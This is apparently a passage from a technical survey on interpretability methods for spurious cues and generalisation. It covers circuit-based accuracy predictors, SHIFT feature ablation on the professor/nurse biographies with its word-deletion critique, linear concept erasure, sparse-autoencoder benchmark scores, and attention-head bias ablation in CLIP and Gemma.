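The score is high if a network recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and uses different circuits for dogs and horses. The researchers computed it for 48 networks, which they trained on three image styles and tested on a fourth. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the new style, where 1 means a perfect ranking. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are collections of images in several styles.

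| Predictor | Data from the new style | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Average thresholded confidence | Unlabelled images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The circuit score predicted accuracy under shift better than plain accuracy on familiar data did, but neither of the estimators that used new images did. The circuit score also ranked networks well when they were all trained with the same method. But it needs training data from several known sources, and with only one source, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Converting scores to accuracies also requires some networks whose accuracy under shift is already known. For example, one network with a score of 0.65 had 89.4% accuracy on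 the new style, and another with 0.49 had 77.8%. Because the method doesn't identify specific cues, it can help someone choose between networks but not decide what to repair.

A similar pattern appears in language models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models transfer a skill between two ways of writing sums more reliably when both formats activate the same internal units. The paper offers no theory of when this relationship should hold.

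In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits keep working on shifted data. Changing a few example images can change the circuit that ordinary circuit discovery finds. The researchers therefore ran discovery on 1,000 random subsets of each class's images, deleting each image with probability 0.6, and kept only the components selected in more than 95% of the subsets. With these settings, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing one image won't change the decision to keep a component.

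On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because they fool standard networks, the full ResNet-101 had 7% accuracy. Ordinary circuits found on familiar images reached 60%, and certified circuits reached 94%. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so these figures are less impressive than they look. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The result suggests that the network contains components for recognising crocodiles that still work under the shift, but those components did not indicate that the full network's accuracy would fall to 7%.

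### The shape of the representation

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser measurement that requires no circuit analysis. The researchers treat the representations of all images in a class as a cloud of points and estimate how many directions the cloud varies in, giving the most weight to points that matter for separating classes. A low number suggests that the network depends on few features, which would fit reliance on a spurious cue, although they didn't test particular cues.

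They used this number and a related one to compare pairs of published networks that shared an architecture but differed in training. For each pair, they forecast which version would do better on nine new sets of classes after the last layer was retrained. The forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Always choosing the version with the lower ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 85 of the same comparisons (67%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all the pairs they tested, so comparing the forecasts with that rule alone exaggerates their advantage. When they kept the classes the same and corrupted the images, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that geometry alone may not expose a spurious correlation.

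### When familiar accuracy is useless

Accuracy on familiar data can't help forecast accuracy under shift if every network being compared gets nearly everything right. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify the training strings by checking either that they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules agreed on every training string but disagreed on new strings such as ")(". All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved differently on the new ones.

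The researchers inspected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier symbols it draws on. Some heads tracked the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which matters only for the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so its absence was less informative than its presence.

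Training settings alone (depth, width and regularisation) predicted a network's rule with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. For combinations of settings that were not in the predictor's training data, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to chance, and to 0.73 for the heads.

Ablating the attention patterns by flattening them made some networks follow the nesting rule more often, so certain heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted it. Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. A network may have backup components that compensate on familiar data but fail elsewhere. A small effect from ablating a cue's feature on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that the network won't rely on that feature after a shift.

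### Predicting errors one input at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal values to predict which of its answers to new inputs to distrust. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on tasks where earlier work had identified at least part of the algorithm it uses. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. To judge the answer to a new question, the researchers take the internal values that carry an intermediate result for that question and insert them into runs on other questions that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as they should under that algorithm, the researchers expect the answer to the new question to be correct.

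Changing the currency format lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. The method separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence. A linear classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's last prompt token scored 0.955 on familiar questions but only 0.627 after the change, so it had itself learned a signal that became unreliable under the shift. Inserting internal values worked best in eight of the ten shifts across five tasks.

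Confidence did better on an instruction-following task with longer prompts (AUC 0.931 against 0.860). It also did slightly better on familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU's subjects have little in common except their format, so only a small part of the model's algorithm is known. The method needs the new question and many additional runs of the model. It can flag a doubtful answer as the model produces it, but it can't predict beforehand how often such answers will occur.

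## Can a cue be found and switched off inside a language-model classifier?

Marks and colleagues tried to repair a text classifier using only data in which the spurious cue always predicts the label. In their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a person inspects the internal features that drive the classifier's predictions and removes those unrelated to the task. On the biographies of professors and nurses, SHIFT worked about as well as training on balanced data. But deleting words such as *she* and *he* from the biographies also works about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary.

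Such data can arise naturally, for instance when the examples of each class come from a different source. Every property of the source then predicts the class. Marks and colleagues also argue that such a cue is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. Nobody can tell from statistics alone which cues were intended, but a person who can read the features may be able to judge.

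### Measuring a feature's effect

SHIFT first has to find the features that matter. It measures each one by its indirect effect, the change in the output when one internal value is replaced and the rest of the model runs as usual. Take two inputs x and x′, an output measure m and a feature with values a(x) and a(x′). Then

effect = m(x, with the feature set to a(x′)) − m(x).

Suppose x is "The teacher", x′ is "The teachers" and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). If m rises sharply when the feature takes its value from x′, the feature carries much of the information that the subject is singular. A biography has no natural counterpart like x′, so SHIFT uses ordinary ablation instead, setting the feature to zero.

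For a pair of inputs, the linear estimate used in attribution becomes

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a(x′) − a(x)).

This estimate can be badly wrong when the classifier is confident. Suppose a single feature supplies the whole margin of 6 by which the right class beats the wrong one. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the loss is 0.002. Setting the feature to zero raises the loss to 0.693, so the true effect is 0.69. The linear estimate is only 0.015 because the loss curve is almost flat at a margin of 6.

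Averaging the slope over ten points, as Marks and colleagues did, gives 0.85 in this example, which is too high but of the right order of magnitude. This takes more computation in deeper models, because features that depend on one another need separate passes.

### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse feature circuit consists of the features with large effects on some behaviour and the connections between them. To build one, Marks and colleagues attach sparse autoencoders at many places in a language model. They treat each feature activation and each reconstruction error as a node, and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold. The strength of a connection is the effect that an earlier node has on the output through its direct influence on a later one.

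They first tried this on grammar, in sentences where the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like *does*". To check a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A circuit that accounts for all of the behaviour scores 1. In Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, about 100 nodes accounted for more than half of the behaviour, while a circuit of individual neurons needed around 1,500. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

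The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, and one error node can hold far more information than one neuron. Removing the errors from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, so the autoencoders had missed information that the model depends on.

The circuits were still readable enough to suggest how the models choose a verb. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and make matching verbs more likely. Others detect the end of the intervening clause, where attention carries forward the information about the subject. The faithfulness test excluded the first third of each circuit because features there mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different ones.

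### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT applies this analysis to a classifier built on a language model:

1. Compute the circuit on the classifier's own training data, with m as the loss on the correct label. Add up each feature's effects over all the words in a text, then average over texts.
2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
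3. Set the irrelevant features to zero on every input. The other features and the reconstruction errors stay as they are.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data, with the irrelevant features still at zero.

The last step looks risky, because the cue still predicts every label in those data. If step 3 left enough of the cue in the representation, the classifier could learn to use it again.

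### The test on biographies

Marks and colleagues averaged Pythia-70M's activations at its second-to-last layer over all the words in a biography. They trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell male professors from female nurses. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as *husband* and *née* more likely. The researchers removed 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession. The 12 they kept included one that responded to *nurse* and *RN* and another that responded to passages about science and academia.

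For Gemma-2-2B, 43 of the circuit's 46 features were judged irrelevant. With only three left, the repaired classifier must have relied largely on features whose individual effects were too small to enter the circuit, or on the reconstruction errors.

They compared SHIFT with several alternatives:

- **Random ablation** removes the same number of features, picked at random.
- **Concept bottleneck probing** replaces each biography's representation with 20 numbers, its similarities to the model's representations of 20 task-related words such as *hospital*, *triage*, *tenure* and *dissertation*. A linear classifier then uses only those numbers.
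- **The feature skyline** removes as many features as SHIFT does, but picks them from the circuit by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set. It therefore uses labels that SHIFT isn't allowed to see.
- **The neuron skyline** does the same with single neurons.
- **The oracle** is a classifier trained on the balanced set.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy counts "professor" as a guess that the person is a man and "nurse" as a guess that the person is a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

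| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random ablation | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
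| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The Pythia figures are the same in the paper's first version (2024) and its conference version (2025), which added Gemma and random ablation.

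These accuracies also show how each classifier behaves when the two signals conflict. In half of the balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer. Let c be the accuracy on that half, and let q be the share of the other half in which the classifier follows profession. Then

profession accuracy = (c + q) / 2
gender accuracy = (c + 1 − q) / 2.

Solving for c and q gives the following figures:

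| Method | Pythia: right when signals agree | Pythia: follows profession when they conflict | Gemma: right when signals agree | Gemma: follows profession when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.3% | 24.5% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% |

When gender and profession conflicted, the original Pythia classifier followed gender about three-quarters of the time. After SHIFT with retraining, it followed profession in 91% of these cases, close to the oracle's 94%. In Gemma, ablation alone also reduced accuracy by 22 points even when gender and profession agreed. Retraining the linear layer on the original data recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without restoring the reliance on gender, so the representation must still have contained the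 information about profession.

SHIFT relies on human judgement to select features, while the feature skyline selects them using labels that SHIFT may not use. On Pythia, SHIFT matched the skyline on profession and did 13 points better on the worst group. On Gemma, it did somewhat worse than the skyline on both.

Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons instead of autoencoder features, but abandoned the attempt because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. In a separate evaluation, people rated the interpretability of the 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task at 81.5 out of 100, and that of the corresponding neurons at 36.0.

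The Gemma test needs two qualifications. Many layers gave equally good accuracy on the ambiguous set, so the researchers used the balanced set to choose the layer whose classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. They used the balanced set for no other choice. They also kept some features with large effects that respond mainly to the marker at the start of every text, because nobody could tell what these features represent.

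Gemma classifiers don't always rely on gender in this way. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma classifiers on male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, accuracy was 86% for profession and 64% for gender. When they trained the classifiers in large batches, gender accuracy fell below 55%. Ambiguous data can therefore produce a classifier that relies mainly on gender or one that relies mainly on profession, depending on settings unrelated to the task, such as batch size.

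### The word-deletion baseline

The main criticism, from 2025, is that the biography task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do. Most of the evidence about gender in a biography comes from a few words. Since the classifier averages activations over the whole text, it can do well by doing little more than counting words.

Ten of the 55 features that SHIFT removed from Pythia come from the embedding, the first stage of the model. The embedding turns each word or word fragment into a fixed vector, before the model has combined it with its neighbours. An embedding feature can therefore respond only to the word itself, and ablating one that responds to *she* is much like deleting *she* from the text. A rerun of the experiment separated these ten features from the other 45 and also tried deleting the words themselves:

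| Change to the Pythia classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate all 55 features and retrain | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words and train on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ablating the ten embedding features alone gave about 24 of the 27 points that SHIFT gained before retraining. Karvonen and colleagues had already found much the same pattern, with 86% accuracy from ablating embedding features, 84% from ablating features in later layers and 88% from ablating both. The gains overlap heavily, presumably because many of the later features carry forward information from the same few words.

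For the last row, the critic deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new linear layer on what remained. This worked as well as SHIFT with retraining, without an autoencoder or any reading of features. A language model wasn't really necessary either. A linear classifier trained only on averaged word embeddings from another model reached 92.7% after the deletion, compared with 89% when trained on balanced data with the words left in.

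The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because SHIFT's classifier used layer 4. When the critic deleted the words and trained on that layer, accuracy was 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only ambiguous data would need a reason to prefer layer 1. Still, deleting words is so easy that even a near tie counts against the claim that this task shows a practical use for sparse autoencoders.

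### Marks's reply

Marks accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task when both can draw on the same information, and he agreed that this refutes any claim that SHIFT is superior. He distinguished whether a method beats simpler tools from whether it works as intended. The experiment succeeded in showing that SHIFT works as intended, since the ablations might have left enough information about gender for a retrained classifier to rely on it again, and that didn't happen.

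He was also wary of the defence that deleting gendered words will fail on harder tasks, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. If SHIFT succeeded here only because removing those features amounts to deleting gendered words, it could fail on the same tasks as deletion.

The runs without embedding features give some evidence against this worry, though Marks called that evidence very weak. Most of SHIFT's effect on Pythia came from the 45 other features, and on Gemma it used no embedding features at all. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% on Pythia by ablating features from a single autoencoder of a newer type at layer 4. But a feature in a later layer may also respond to little more than the word *she*, so none of these runs shows that SHIFT can remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

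### Finding a cue nobody suspected

Marks pointed out that SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words, because it doesn't require anyone to suspect gender beforehand. SHIFT shows a person the features that affect the classifier's output, and these may include the cue even if nobody was looking for it. The biography experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what to expect.

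In this case, a much simpler search would probably have worked, because *she* and *he* should come near the top of any list of the words that best separate the two classes. *UNMASK* extends this kind of search, still without using internal features. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that tests whether a text contains the pattern. The method then uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the method checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. This confirmed that one classifier trained on MultiNLI relied on nine of the ten candidate patterns, and that another relied on six.

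As designed, this procedure couldn't run on the professor and nurse biographies, because before any editing it looks for texts in which the pattern occurs with the other label, and the ambiguous set has none. But the editing test doesn't need such texts. Someone could replace *she* with a neutral word in a nurse's biography and see whether the classifier's answer changes. SHIFT's advantage would then be limited to cues that no short program can detect in the text, which are also the hardest to remove by deleting words.

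*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool meant to make the inspection step easier. Users examine a text classifier through an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. The tool ranks the features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them, so that a person can start with the most suspicious ones. Ranking by errors would help little on an ambiguous set.

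### A test that would settle it

A test that separates SHIFT from word deletion needs a cue that depends on the meaning of a passage rather than on a short list of words. The cue and the label should always agree in training, and the people applying each method should get the same data and no hint about the cue. If SHIFT did clearly better than deletion on a balanced set, that would show that the internal features helped. If both methods failed, Marks's worry would look justified.

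Marks suggested the Amazon review task of Karvonen and colleagues as a possible test. It pairs two kinds of product, such as books and CDs, with positive and negative reviews. If all the book reviews in training are positive and all the CD reviews are negative, a classifier meant to identify the product could rely on sentiment instead. Deleting words like *great* and *terrible* would not fully remove this cue, because "I stopped playing it after a week" is negative without any such word. Karvonen and colleagues ran the task on Gemma-2-2B, but not on Pythia-70M because its representations were poor at identifying the product category. They were comparing autoencoders and didn't try word deletion.

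Later work has mostly used these tasks as a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses both the biographies and the Amazon reviews to evaluate a new kind of autoencoder, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the benchmark to evaluate a new way of training autoencoders. A higher score means that one autoencoder isolates the cue better than another, but it doesn't show whether an autoencoder was needed. No one seems to have directly compared SHIFT with word deletion on the Amazon reviews yet.

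*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest rerun of SHIFT. It keeps the task of telling professors from nurses and extends the method to Gemma-2-9B, which has nine billion parameters. It also tests CircuitLasso, a way of finding the features to inspect with less computation. CircuitLasso takes the features at a single layer, fits a linear regression that predicts the label from as few of them as possible, and ranks them by their weights. The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

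| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Oracle | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

The Pythia figures for SHIFT are identical to the original ones, so they probably aren't an independent replication, but the results on the larger model are new. On that model, SHIFT again did much worse without retraining, with 77.1% for profession. CircuitLasso did as well as SHIFT after retraining and took about two minutes on the largest model, compared with SHIFT's 15, not counting the time people spent reading features. On this task, a plain regression can replace the estimates of indirect effects.

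Yin and colleagues didn't include word deletion, but their results for concept bottleneck probing raise a similar problem. On Pythia, its profession accuracy was about 10 points below that of SHIFT with retraining, and its worst-group accuracy was 21 points below. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 1.3 points behind on profession and 1.2 points ahead on the worst group. Like SHIFT, it doesn't require anyone to suspect gender. It needs only a list of task-related words, and it discards any information that similarity to those words doesn't capture. So with a large enough model, someone who can describe what the classifier should use may be able to repair it without finding out which cue it was using.

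## How cleanly can one cue be removed from a representation?

One way to repair a biography classifier that relies on gender is to remove gender from its representation. This can go wrong if some of the cue remains and the classifier keeps using it, or if the removal also destroys information the task needs. Linear erasure uses examples labelled for the cue to find the directions that predict it, then projects those directions out. Sparse-feature ablation, the approach behind SHIFT, sets entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to zero.

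### Linear erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. It begins by training a linear classifier to predict the cue from the representation x. If the unit vector w points along the classifier's weights, the method replaces x with

x − (w·x)w,

which has no component along w. It then trains another classifier on the result and repeats both steps until no linear classifier predicts the cue better than chance. Each round removes a dimension, along with anything else the network stored there.

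LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. It makes the smallest change to the representation that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the cue. For a cue z that is either 0 or 1,

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p is the share of examples with the cue, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations with and without it. The covariance is zero exactly when the two averages coincide. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing every score with that average can't increase the expected loss, so no linear classifier does better than a constant guess. A nonlinear one might, for example if the two groups differ in spread.

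### Why erasure fails on an ambiguous set

In the ambiguous biographies, the cue z (gender) equals the label y (profession) in every example. If r(x) is the representation after erasure, then

Cov(r(x), y) = Cov(r(x), z) = 0.

Making the representation uncorrelated with gender also made it uncorrelated with profession. A linear classifier retrained on these biographies does no better than chance, and the old classifier now gives nurses and professors the same average score.

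The erasure doesn't reliably remove gender from new data either. Suppose the core feature c and the cue s are each +1 or −1, and the representation is the pair (c, s). In the ambiguous set, every example lies at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so the direction that predicts the cue is (1, 1). Projecting it out leaves a multiple of c − s, which is zero for every training example but is still correlated with the cue in balanced data.

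Having a few examples where the core feature and the cue disagree helps only a little. If they agree in 95% of examples, the same calculation leaves a multiple of c − 0.9s. This quantity always has the same sign as the core feature, but its size is 1.9 when the two disagree and only 0.1 when they agree, so a little noise would hide the core feature in the 95% of examples where they agree.

Linear erasure can work if examples from elsewhere separate the cue from the label, such as general web text labelled for the gender of the person described. The direction to remove is then (0, 1), and c is unchanged. Someone has to suspect gender and label it, and the network has to represent gender in the same way in both kinds of text. Sparse-feature ablation also relies on general text, because the autoencoder learns its dictionary from it. Many women in that text aren't nurses, so the dictionary can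 give gender and profession separate entries. A person then judges which entries to remove, instead of using labels.

### Scoring the removal

How well ablation works depends on the dictionary. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark compares dictionaries using an automatic version of SHIFT that Karvonen and colleagues developed. It later became one of eight measures in a widely used benchmark suite, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe. The test trains a linear classifier on an ambiguous set, ablates N features and measures accuracy on a balanced set. The score is

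S = (A_ablated − A_before) / (A_oracle − A_before),

where A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means that ablation gained nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. By this formula, SHIFT with human-chosen features and no retraining scored 0.86 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B.

No person reads features in the automatic version. The test trains a second linear classifier to predict the cue itself and ranks each feature by

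(v·w)(ā₁ − ā₀),

where v is the feature's direction in the dictionary, w is the second classifier's weight vector, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activations with and without the cue. The test therefore measures how well a dictionary isolates a known, labelled cue. It doesn't measure whether anyone could have found the cue by reading features.

*SAEBench* compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, scored best on this test. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve these autoencoders in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. During training, they replaced a random 30% of the words or word fragments in each text with "..." to make the autoencoder less likely to merge features that often occur together. The table gives the resulting scores.

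| Features active at once | Pythia-160M, ordinary | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best of these autoencoders closed only a third of the gap. *Aligned Training* instead ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that writes it back into the representation. This raised the score at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once.

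Small differences in this score mean little, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends not using it at all. Chanin ran the test five times on one Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. Chanin calculated from the spread that the scores of two autoencoders, each tested once, must differ by about 0.03 with 10 features ablated, or 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be reliable. Training adds more noise. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each, a different variant scored highest for each seed with 10 features ablated.

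The score can also move in the wrong direction. With 500 features ablated, it fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, and even with 10 it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial data with known true features, when many features were ablated, the score was negatively correlated with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that scores rose during training on average, so the result depends on the autoencoder and the number of features ablated. The larger gains from masking exceed Chanin's threshold for 10 features, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues report only one figure per setting, without the spread across training runs.

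### What ablation leaves behind

Removing part of a cue may not be enough. The earlier two-cue classifier with a = 1 and b = 1.5 is right 31% of the time when the spurious cue points to the wrong class. Removing half of that cue's weight raises this to 60%, and removing all of it raises it to 84%.

One reason for incomplete removal is that a network often spreads the same evidence over many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. Sharma picked eight autoencoder features that responded mostly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and set the feature to zero throughout the images containing them, which changed no predictions. Blurring the patch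 and its immediate neighbours changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random region.

The classifier received only the autoencoder's reconstruction in those runs, so reconstruction error can't explain why ablation did so little, and the remaining evidence must have been in other features. The comparison favours blurring, which destroys everything visible in up to nine patches, while ablation removes a single feature. The aircraft parts are also core features rather than spurious cues, though a classifier could spread evidence about a background across features in the same way.

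Autoencoder training can make this worse. To keep few features active, an autoencoder may learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs, instead of one for all mammals. Ablating the apparent mammal feature would then miss pigs. *SAEBench* measures this problem, called feature absorption, separately.

Part of a cue may also be missing from the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this with the professor and nurse biographies on Pythia-70M. They used five biographies as a query to retrieve similar passages from general text, then specialised the existing autoencoders by training them further on those passages. They repeated the experiment with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set after ablation, and its last column gives worst-group accuracy after retraining.

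| Dictionary | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, full size | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one-eighth size | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one-eighth size | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Cutting entries from a dictionary moves their content into the reconstruction error, which SHIFT leaves in the network. With the small general dictionary, the classifier followed profession in about 62% of the cases where gender and profession conflicted. After retraining on the ambiguous set, the figure was 61% with this dictionary and 91% with the small specialised one. Retraining therefore worked only when ablation had already removed most of the cue.

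It is less certain that specialisation helps at full size. The figures for the full general dictionary are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human-chosen features, whereas Muhamed and colleagues chose features using labels from the balanced set. Those labels may account for some of the 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy.

A cue can also reach the output by several routes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on FACET, a collection of photographs of people at work. CLIP labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. The researchers looked for attention heads whose output matched phrases about gender more closely than phrases about the profession. They chose four of the network's 384 heads and replaced each one's output with its average over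 all images. The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell to 55%, and the share labelled correctly rose from 13% to 30%. One head in the last layer produced most of this change.

Over all 19 professions with a significant gender disparity, the effect was much smaller. Cramér's V, which measures the association between gender and predicted profession on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381, so the chosen heads carried information about gender, but most of the association remained without them. For age, ablating three heads barely changed the overall association (from 0.224 to 0.222). The age disparity was largest among guards, and it rose slightly after the ablation. An attempt to blind a CoinRun agent to particular objects was also incomplete.

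### What ablation removes by mistake

The gender heads also helped CLIP recognise nurses. Before the ablation, it correctly identified 83% of female nurses and 45% of male nurses. Ablating the four heads raised accuracy on doctors by 7.6 points but lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to locate bias and advise against relying on it to repair bias.

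Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for this kind of damage in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of names or professions and asked it to assign a gender or race to each. They also asked what level of education each profession requires. A clean removal would reduce stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising the gender or race associated with a name.

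The researchers ablated 100 features per layer and compared choosing them by attribution with choosing them by correlation, which selects features whose activation rises and falls with a demographic label. They measured bias as how far the model's answers departed from an even split for gender and race, and from US labour statistics for education.

| Features ablated | Change in bias | Other changes |
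|---|---|---|
| Attribution, gender of names | Gender −6.1% | Name accuracy +0.8% |
| Attribution, race of names | Race −34.2% | Name accuracy −2.1% |
| Correlation, race of professions | Race: little change | Name accuracy −14.5% |
| Attribution, education | Education +75.5% | Gender bias −9.7%, race bias −9.4% |
| Correlation, education | Education −30.7% | Gender bias −4%, race bias +3% |

Attribution worked better for gender and race but failed badly for education. After the ablation, the model answered "bachelor's degree" for almost every teacher, and its answers for counsellors shifted from master's to bachelor's degrees. The removed features had apparently helped it distinguish the requirements of different professions. High attribution shows that a feature affects the answer, but both core features and spurious cues can do that.

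The reductions for gender and race should be read with caution, because an ablation that merely made the answers more random would also bring them closer to an even split. Name accuracy changed little in the first two rows, which makes this explanation less likely there. Ablating only the features that both methods selected is not necessarily safer, since for race it could increase bias by more than 95%.

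### Sparse features against linear probes

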